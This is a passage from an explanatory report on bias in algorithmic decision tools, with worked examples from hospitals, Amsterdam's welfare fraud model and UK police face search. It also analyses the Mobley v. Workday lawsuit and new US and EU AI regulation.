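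Judges may also have had aims that the model ignored, such as keeping a parent with their children. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues discuss this possibility but can't completely rule it out with their data. Another weakness is that the simulation assumes courts would follow the model's recommendations. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that when Kentucky required judges to consider a simpler risk score, releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial did not fall.

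Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) raised a different objection in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. Using New York data, they estimated that a model of this kind would discriminate against Black defendants even without race as an input, recommending release less often for them than for White defendants who would have behaved the same way. In separate work, they found that the city's judges also discriminated.

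A court deciding whether to deploy a biased model has to compare current practice with what judges would do once they had the model, which only a field trial can show. It also has to consider what else the same money might pay for, such as text messages reminding defendants of their court dates or a simpler tool with a smaller bias.

### When both groups gain but the gap widens

Suppose a hospital serves two groups, A and B, with 1,000 ill people in each. This is how many of them its clinicians find now and how many a new tool would find:

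| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians find | 750 | 700 | 50 |
| Tool finds | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| Clinicians miss | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| Tool misses | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The tool finds 150 more ill people in group A and 100 more in group B, but it doubles the gap in missed diagnoses between the groups. An ill person in group B is 1.2 times as likely as one in group A to go undiagnosed without the tool, and twice as likely with it.

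The case for deploying the tool is that it finds 250 more people and leaves neither group worse off. If these figures cover a year, each month of delay leaves undiagnosed about 21 people the tool would have found, 8 of them in group B. Refusing the tool because of the gap would be a form of levelling down.

Delay is easiest to justify if waiting will produce a better tool. A developer that wants the sale has a reason to collect more data from group B, and may lose interest once the hospital has paid. But the hospital could buy the tool now under a contract that requires an improvement by a fixed date, so delay makes sense only if the developer would ignore that requirement or the fix is nearly ready.

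Another argument for delay is that the tool may leave some patients worse off even if it finds more cases overall. The 800 people it finds in group B may not include all of the 700 whom clinicians find. If it misses 60 of those 700, it harms those 60 and helps 160 whom clinicians would have missed. The hospital can avoid this harm by having clinicians examine patients as before and using the tool only to add diagnoses, provided the clinicians don't start to rely on it.

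False alarms could change the answer as well. Suppose each group also has 9,000 healthy people, and false alarms in each group rise from 400 with clinicians to 900 with the tool. In group A, the tool causes 500 more false alarms and finds 150 more ill people, which is about 3.3 extra false alarms for each extra diagnosis. In group B, it causes 5 extra false alarms for each extra diagnosis. If the hospital thinks a missed illness does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the tool benefits group A and harms group B, even though it finds more illness in both. The hospital has to ask doctors and patients how bad each error is, because it can't get that weight from the data. The answer will differ between a false alarm that leads to a blood test and one that leads to surgery.

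If a missed illness is much worse than a false alarm, the best choice is probably to deploy the tool and add checks for group B. The tool would leave 8,300 people in group B unflagged, and 200 of them would be ill. A second test that caught half of those patients would raise the number of diagnoses in group B to 900, the same as in group A, but the hospital would have to run it 83 times for each extra diagnosis. Testing only the people who scored just below the threshold would cost less and might find many of the same patients. If the hospital can't afford any extra checks, deploying the tool still seems better than leaving 250 more people undiagnosed.

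### How much evidence is enough

The example assumes the hospital knows the true numbers. With 1,000 ill people in each group, the tool's 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gap is real. With only 50 in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, and there might be no gap.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for such cases, which they call Statistical Actionability. It combines three kinds of evidence with the context of the decision:

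- signal, meaning the size of the gap and the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter
- precision, for example the width of the margin of error
- adequacy, such as the number of ill people in the smaller group
- context, which includes the cost of acting, the harm from waiting and whether the organisation can reverse its decision

The rule then leads to one of four recommendations. An organisation should correct the bias if the evidence is strong, precise and based on enough people. It should collect more data if the gap may be important but the group is too small, and monitor the system if there is a possible concern that doesn't yet justify either response. Otherwise it should take no action. In the hospital example, the recommendation would probably be to correct the bias if there were 1,000 ill people in each group, and to collect more data if there were 50.

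Fan and Wang compared their rule with the common practice of acting whenever the measured gap passes a limit. In simulations, this was the result:

| | Acting on the gap alone | Statistical Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms about bias | 37.4% | 3.7% |
| Missed bias | 16.1% | 4.8% |
| Average cost of decisions | 1.195 | 0.966 |

The average cost fell by 19.2%, much less than either kind of error did, presumably because collecting data and monitoring also have costs. The researchers chose those costs and gave missed bias more weight than false alarms, so an organisation with different costs could get a different saving.

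In 38 audits of standard research datasets, acting on the gap alone would have meant correcting the model in 32. Under the new rule, only 8 of those 32 would go to correction, while 20 would go to data collection and 4 to monitoring. Nobody knows which of the 38 models needed correcting, so these results show only that the rule is more cautious about correcting models.

In a simulation, researchers know the true bias and can count mistakes exactly, but they can't learn whether a hospital would collect the data it was told to collect, or what would happen to patients in the meantime. The rule did worst where harmful bias was very rare. There, a version the researchers had tuned on other cases waited too long, and its decisions led to 54.5% more loss than the best possible rule's, though still less than acting on the gap alone. Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious harms may call for precautions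 before the evidence is complete.

A group can also be stuck in the "collect data" category for years because it is small. If the tool is already running, the group is exposed to a possible bias during that time. A hospital could avoid this by adding the extra checks first and removing them if the data show they aren't needed.

### Testing a model on a hospital's own patients

Many hospitals do not test predictive models on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested them for bias.

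A US government brief on the 2024 survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), puts the share of hospitals that evaluated such models for bias higher, at 74%. Neither figure shows how good the tests were, since a hospital could truthfully answer yes after comparing men with women once, on a few dozen cases.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models if they built their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. A small independent hospital may not employ anyone who can do the analysis. It may also have too few cases. If 40 people a year from one ethnic group have the illness, measuring a moderate gap would take decades. The hospital may not have recorded patients' ethnicity or what happened to them after they went home.

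Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that AI companies have become more restrictive about their data and models. Outsiders can often only send in cases and look at the answers. They can measure error rates this way, but they can't find out why the rates differ or what label the developer used.

A hospital that can run the software can at least test it silently for a few months. The tool scores real patients, nobody sees the scores, and the hospital later compares them with the patients' outcomes and the clinicians' own decisions. This protects patients from the tool's errors and keeps the tool from influencing the outcomes and decisions it is compared with. Small hospitals can pool their data, or make the supplier's payment depend on results at similar hospitals. If none of this is possible, a hospital has little basis for letting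 the tool rule out treatment, though it might still use the tool to suggest extra tests.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam followed most of these steps and still ended up with a model it couldn't defend. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project in detail. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

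Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and advocates. The council called for the project to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

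The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its results, calculated several for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
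| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it considered the last too focused on the model's efficiency.

Staff first tested the model on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

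To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had made errors, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. They did the reverse for applicants without errors. This nearly closed the gap by nationality, but Lighthouse Reports found that it widened a gap the city had not checked, between full-time parents and everyone else.

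The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry records the city's view that the corrected model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But when the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

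According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The threshold was probably one reason, because more than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed.

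By contrast, the city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. An inconclusive result is plausible because the pilot was small. If it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often, but the gap of 3.3 percentage points would be within the margin of error of 3.6 points. There was also no good comparison because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during those months.

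The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, Groot Wassink's condition was that the city could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No system could meet it. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher in Eindhoven, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. Amsterdam's caseworkers could not meet the condition either, but the city went back to relying on them. It promised a report on their biases and has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected that returning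 to the caseworkers was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own bias.

If Lighthouse Reports is right about the model's accuracy, stopping was still the better choice, because the model had no benefit to outweigh the harm of investigating the wrong people. If the city's research platform is right, the evidence favoured collecting more data, which the city could have done by running the model silently while caseworkers made the decisions, as in the first test. In either case, the city had measured a bias in its old process and had as much reason to correct that as to correct the model.

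### The British police's face-search threshold

British police made the opposite choice after tests established a bias. Officers can compare a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says they do this about 25,000 times a month. The software returns possible matches that score above a threshold, and trained staff then examine them.

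Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, use internal documents to describe how police responded to bias in their system. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the system produced wrong matches more often for Black people, women and anyone aged 40 or younger. Their coordinating body, the National Police Chiefs' Council, raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month.

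The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the trade-off. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 photographs. For some searches, the collection included the volunteer's photograph, so the laboratory could measure how often the software found it. For others, the photograph was left out, so any match was false.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, Black women | False match, White women | False match, White men |
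|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

News reports often say that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. That ratio comes from the 0.80 threshold, where the rate for White women is based on about one false match. At 0.70 the ratio is only about 5, but Black women are far worse off, because 72% of their searches produce a false match, compared with 10% at 0.80. Someone choosing a threshold should therefore look at each group's own rate rather than the ratio between groups. By that standard, raising the threshold helped everyone who might be wrongly matched, and it helped Black women most.

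However, a higher threshold also makes the software miss more of the people it should find. At 0.90 it missed 8% of them overall, with rates of 13% for Black people and 2% for Asian people. It would probably miss more in real cases, because the laboratory used good photographs and security cameras often produce poor ones.

The Home Office and the police would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they were using, but the Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the system reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups were large.

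The number of lost leads is a weak measure of what the police gave up, because a lead means only that the software suggested someone. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% in the share producing a lead would mean 10,500 fewer searches with one, but some of those leads would have been wrong. To weigh the harms, the council needed to know how many lost leads would have identified the right person, and for what crimes. The published figures don't include this. With that information, the council might have kept the higher threshold for most searches and allowed a lower one, with a second reviewer, for the most serious crimes.

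Instead, the police relied on staff to reject wrong matches. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. A year later, police inspectors found this safeguard unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators didn't know that a match was not evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

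The police had options besides the two thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the software dated from 2020 and that its maker had updated it several times since. The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company and says the new software can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

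Outsiders could not challenge the decision because they didn't know about it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it had learned of the bias only the week before, more than a year after police chiefs did. Essex police, by contrast, suspended a different kind of system, live cameras that scan passers-by. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force did so after researchers found the cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than others.

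### Monitoring a system and switching it off

Smart Check passed its fairness test and failed within months of going live, so a good result before launch isn't enough. Vadlamani and colleagues give several reasons why systems change. The people a system assesses may come to differ from those in its training data, users may respond to its output in unexpected ways, and the true outcomes may arrive late or never. A hospital or agency would need to track at least the following:

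| What to track, for each group | Why |
|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | It is available at once, so a sudden change gives an early warning |
| True and false positive rates | The errors may no longer match those in the local test |
| Outcomes for a random sample of unflagged people | Ordinary records may leave out the cases the tool missed |
| Decisions that staff overrule | Reviewers can remove a bias or add one |
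| Updates to the software, equipment or forms | They can explain a change in the other figures |
| Complaints and appeals | They can draw attention to a harm that nobody thought to measure |

The sample of unflagged people is the easiest item to neglect. If doctors test only the patients whom the tool flags, nobody will find the illness it misses, and its true positive rate will look perfect. In the earlier example, 200 of group B's 8,300 unflagged people were ill. Testing a random 500 of those 8,300 would find about 12 ill people, and finding 30 would be a clear sign that the tool had become worse.

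Police forces also need to check who is in the database they search. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says all forces should routinely test for discriminatory outcomes, whether these come from the technology, its training data or the make-up of a watchlist.

Stopping conditions should be numerical and should specify what to do when the results are uncertain. The hospital might agree to withdraw the tool if it finds fewer than 70% of the ill people in group B, since clinicians found 70% without it. Suppose the tool finds 65 of the first 100 ill people in that group. Its true rate could be from about 56% to 74%. A hospital that requires proof that the tool is worse than its clinicians will keep using it, while one that requires proof that the tool is at least as good will stop. Amsterdam required proof that its model was good enough to use.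 That seems right for a tool that can deny someone treatment or bring them under investigation, as long as current practice could also meet the standard.

The hospital can respond to some failures without withdrawing the tool. If the tool does badly only in group B, the hospital can temporarily restrict it to group A, provided this is lawful and clinicians still see group B's patients as before. If a software update caused the problem, the hospital can restore the previous version. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a correction after launch has to happen quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. The hospital should therefore prepare these options in advance and name someone with the authority to use them.

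An organization that deploys a system also has to keep the process it replaced in working order. A hospital that has reassigned its triage nurses can't switch off a triage tool overnight, even if it has set clear conditions for doing so. Staff who have worked with a biased tool may repeat its mistakes, so the hospital should keep measuring errors in each group for some time after withdrawing it.

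## What the law requires of those who build and use biased systems

Ordinary discrimination law applies to a decision whether a person or a program makes it. Newer laws add duties specific to AI, such as testing a hiring tool or telling applicants that a program assessed them. Lawmakers have delayed or rewritten several of these laws, some before they took effect.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

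An employer that told its software to mark down applicants over 40 would be guilty of disparate treatment. If the software instead favored recent degrees, and so rejected far more older applicants without a good enough reason, the claim would be disparate impact. Disparate-impact claims suit AI bias better because they don't require proof of intent, and developers rarely intend their systems to be biased.

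In a US hiring case about race or sex, the applicants must first show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have worked as well with less disparity. Age cases are easier to defend because the employer only needs to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age. A hiring tool that produces a gap between groups can therefore be lawful, but much depends on whether anyone looked for a better one.

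Some corrections for bias are unlawful. Since 1991, federal law has barred US employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. Employers have more freedom to change what a hiring tool measures.

### The four-fifths rule

Federal guidelines from 1978 give employers a rough test for disparate impact. A group's selection rate counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

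Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%). The ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70, so the tool fails. It would need to pass 48 women to reach 0.80.

The rule works badly with small numbers. If the tool passed 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would be 0.67, and passing one more woman would raise it to 0.83. The rule can also miss large differences when most people pass. A tool that passes 95% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.84, although it rejects women at four times the rate of men. Courts treat the rule only as a starting point because it compares selection rates and can't show whether the tool chose the right people.

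### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

The main US test of who is liable for a biased hiring tool began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). Many employers use Workday's software to collect and screen applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and had got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

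Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, and none of the employers. The federal laws he relied on cover employers, their agents and employment agencies, but they don't mention software companies. In January 2024 the court dismissed his first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. He returned the next month with the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, 2024). In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

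Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory that July. She explained that the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin, 2024). A company becomes an agent in this sense if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools took part in these decisions rather than applying each employer's criteria by rote. It made no difference that software did the work, because earlier courts had considered which function the employer delegated, not how the agent carried it out.

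Lin tested the opposite view with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and its customers don't know about the screening. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about it to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed, then, that nobody would be liable if the vendor weren't liable as an agent.

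Whether a vendor can be held liable as an employer's agent also matters when nobody means any harm. The vendor usually knows how the tool works and can correct it for every customer at once, while an employer may have only the tool's scores. An applicant who could sue only employers would have to find out which of a hundred companies had used the tool and sue each one separately. Agent liability gives the vendor a reason to look for bias before anyone complains. Employers are still liable for their own decisions.

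Lin allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed but dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, because Mobley had not alleged that the company intended its tools to be used to discriminate.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 the case became a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into, for applicants aged 40 and over. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rests on the applicants sharing one question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older people. Workday had suggested that the group might number in the hundreds of millions. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, was no reason to leave people uninformed. The legal standard at this stage was low, and the only direct consequence was that applicants would receive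 a notice, after which more than 15,000 joined.

In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A company can therefore test its own product without creating evidence for the other side, which may encourage testing. But it also means that the people best placed to know whether a tool is biased can keep their findings secret.

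On 22 June, Lin let claims under California's employment law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the law can cover Workday's conduct in California even if the applicant lives elsewhere, because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. They add that Workday would be directly liable for what it did on the employers' behalf, whether or not the employers were liable too.

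Lin also allowed one plaintiff's disability claim, which concerns asthma and cancer survivorship, according to HR Dive. The plaintiff argues that a tool can infer illness from a gap in employment for medical leave, much as a model can infer sex from the wording of a résumé.

In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The parties dispute whether federal age law lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue for disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that it doesn't, so a later appeal could still end this part of the case.

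### What Workday argued in November 2026

The plaintiffs now want to represent whole classes of applicants, who would be included unless they opted out. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says it "made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

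Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and the nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison seems weak because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected everywhere, so their reports would look much the same whether or not the tool was biased.

 A proper test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

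That test may be hard to run. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Ages could be estimated from details such as graduation years, like the 1995 on Mobley's résumé, but those estimates would be open to challenge.

These are one side's arguments, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

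### New York City's bias audits

A lawsuit comes after the harm. Several governments have tried to prevent it by requiring tests or disclosures:

| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audit, published results, notice to applicants | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | No using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, disclosure of AI's role in layoffs | These duties began on 1 October 2026 |
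| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, correction of data, human review | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, access to information, a right to opt out in some cases | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Checks on data, documentation, human oversight, monitoring | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An independent auditor has to calculate the selection rate for each sex, race and combination of the two, then divide it by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using a tool that does badly. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it would not have tested two of Mobley's three original complaints.

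Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool's output outweighs the other factors in a decision or can override a person's judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or had no tool that the law covers.

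The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants were unlikely to complain in large numbers, because a rejected applicant can't know the selection rates. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they do little to deter violations if nobody checks for them.

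### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required organisations using AI to take steps to prevent discrimination, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement. The governor signed the narrower replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, warns that xAI's case could delay the replacement too, although in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave its start date as 1 January.

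The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. An organisation must tell people beforehand that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not "default to the system output".

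That last condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because reviewers may not realise how closely they are following the AI, as happened in the shortlist experiment. The act requires developers to disclose the limitations they know about but does not require anyone to test for bias, so a careless developer has less to disclose than a careful one.

The act's rules on liability may have more effect. A developer and the organisation using its tool share liability for unlawful discrimination according to their fault, if the organisation used the tool as the developer intended. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own wrongdoing to the other. For claims under Colorado law, these rules settle much of what Mobley and Workday have spent three years arguing about.

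Most of the act does not apply to hospitals. It exempts medical devices under FDA oversight and organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except in their role as employers. A hospital still has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and to give an explanation if a tool helps decide who gets financial assistance.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time job.

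The detailed rules were still in dispute this autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules.

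Since 1 October, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by blaming AI. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, calls this the strictest such provision in any state. However, Colorado's act contains a similar clause, and Lin had already reached much the same position under federal law. Mills also reports that Connecticut employers must say in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved, though this doesn't show whom the layoffs affected.

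### The EU AI Act

The EU's law is the most demanding on paper. It classes many uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and many medical devices. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The oversight rules mention automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must appoint competent overseers and monitor the results, and public bodies must also assess the likely effects on people's rights before using them.

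These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that developers would follow to comply were running late.

The act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify which fairness measure to use, so a city in Amsterdam's position would still have to choose a measure itself.

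European privacy rules restrict the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, which can prevent developers from checking their systems for bias. The AI Act lets them use this data for that purpose when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 changes extend this permission beyond high-risk systems.

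### Rules for US health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a 2024 regulation has required the hospitals, doctors and insurers it covers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or national origin as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty covers simple equations as well as AI, so it would include the old kidney and lung formulas.

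Starting from the inputs can miss biased tools, because a hospital searching for tools with a race input would have overlooked the program that predicted health costs. The regulation also generally bans discrimination through such tools, but a hospital would have to discover the bias some other way. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, which left the duty in place for race, age and disability.

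A hospital also needs information from the vendor. Since January 2025, federal certification rules have required developers of health-record software to supply details of the predictive tools they provide, such as the data behind them, whether race is an input and how the developer tested for fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping this requirement to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital that wants the information would be wise to require it in the contract.

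### The federal retreat and the neutrality rules

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In September, the EEOC, which had supported Mobley little more than a year before the order, told its staff to close their remaining disparate-impact cases. In December, the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

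Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But they now have to pay for the investigation themselves, and getting the data can take a long time, as the Workday case shows. The administration has also challenged state AI laws in a separate order, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says has complicated matters for companies in Colorado.

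The federal government has also added a different kind of bias rule for its own purchases. Under a July 2025 order, federal agencies may buy only LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documentation and a way for users to report problems. Its guidance did not settle how to measure neutrality.

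Rules against political bias and rules against discrimination barely overlap. A model could write equally good essays for both political parties and still rate women's chest pain as less urgent than men's.

### Whether these duties improve decisions

The best argument for compulsory testing is that organisations often don't test unless they have to, as the 2023 hospital survey found. Publicity can also prompt companies to act, as it did for those named in the first audit of face-analysis software. Published results also help buyers compare products.

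Critics reply that a duty to publish can easily become mere paperwork. New York's experience supports them, although a count of missing audits can't show whether employers that commissioned an audit then chose better tools. Compliance costs money even when it changes nothing, and a small employer may find it easier to give up a useful tool than to pay for an audit.

Much of the trouble in New York comes from incentives. An employer that posts a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while one that decides the law doesn't apply to it runs a small risk of a modest fine. A regulator could change that by asking every large employer which tools it uses and checking a random sample of the answers. Notices to individuals help when the problem is something the person can spot, such as a wrong date or a missing qualification, but they will rarely reveal bias.
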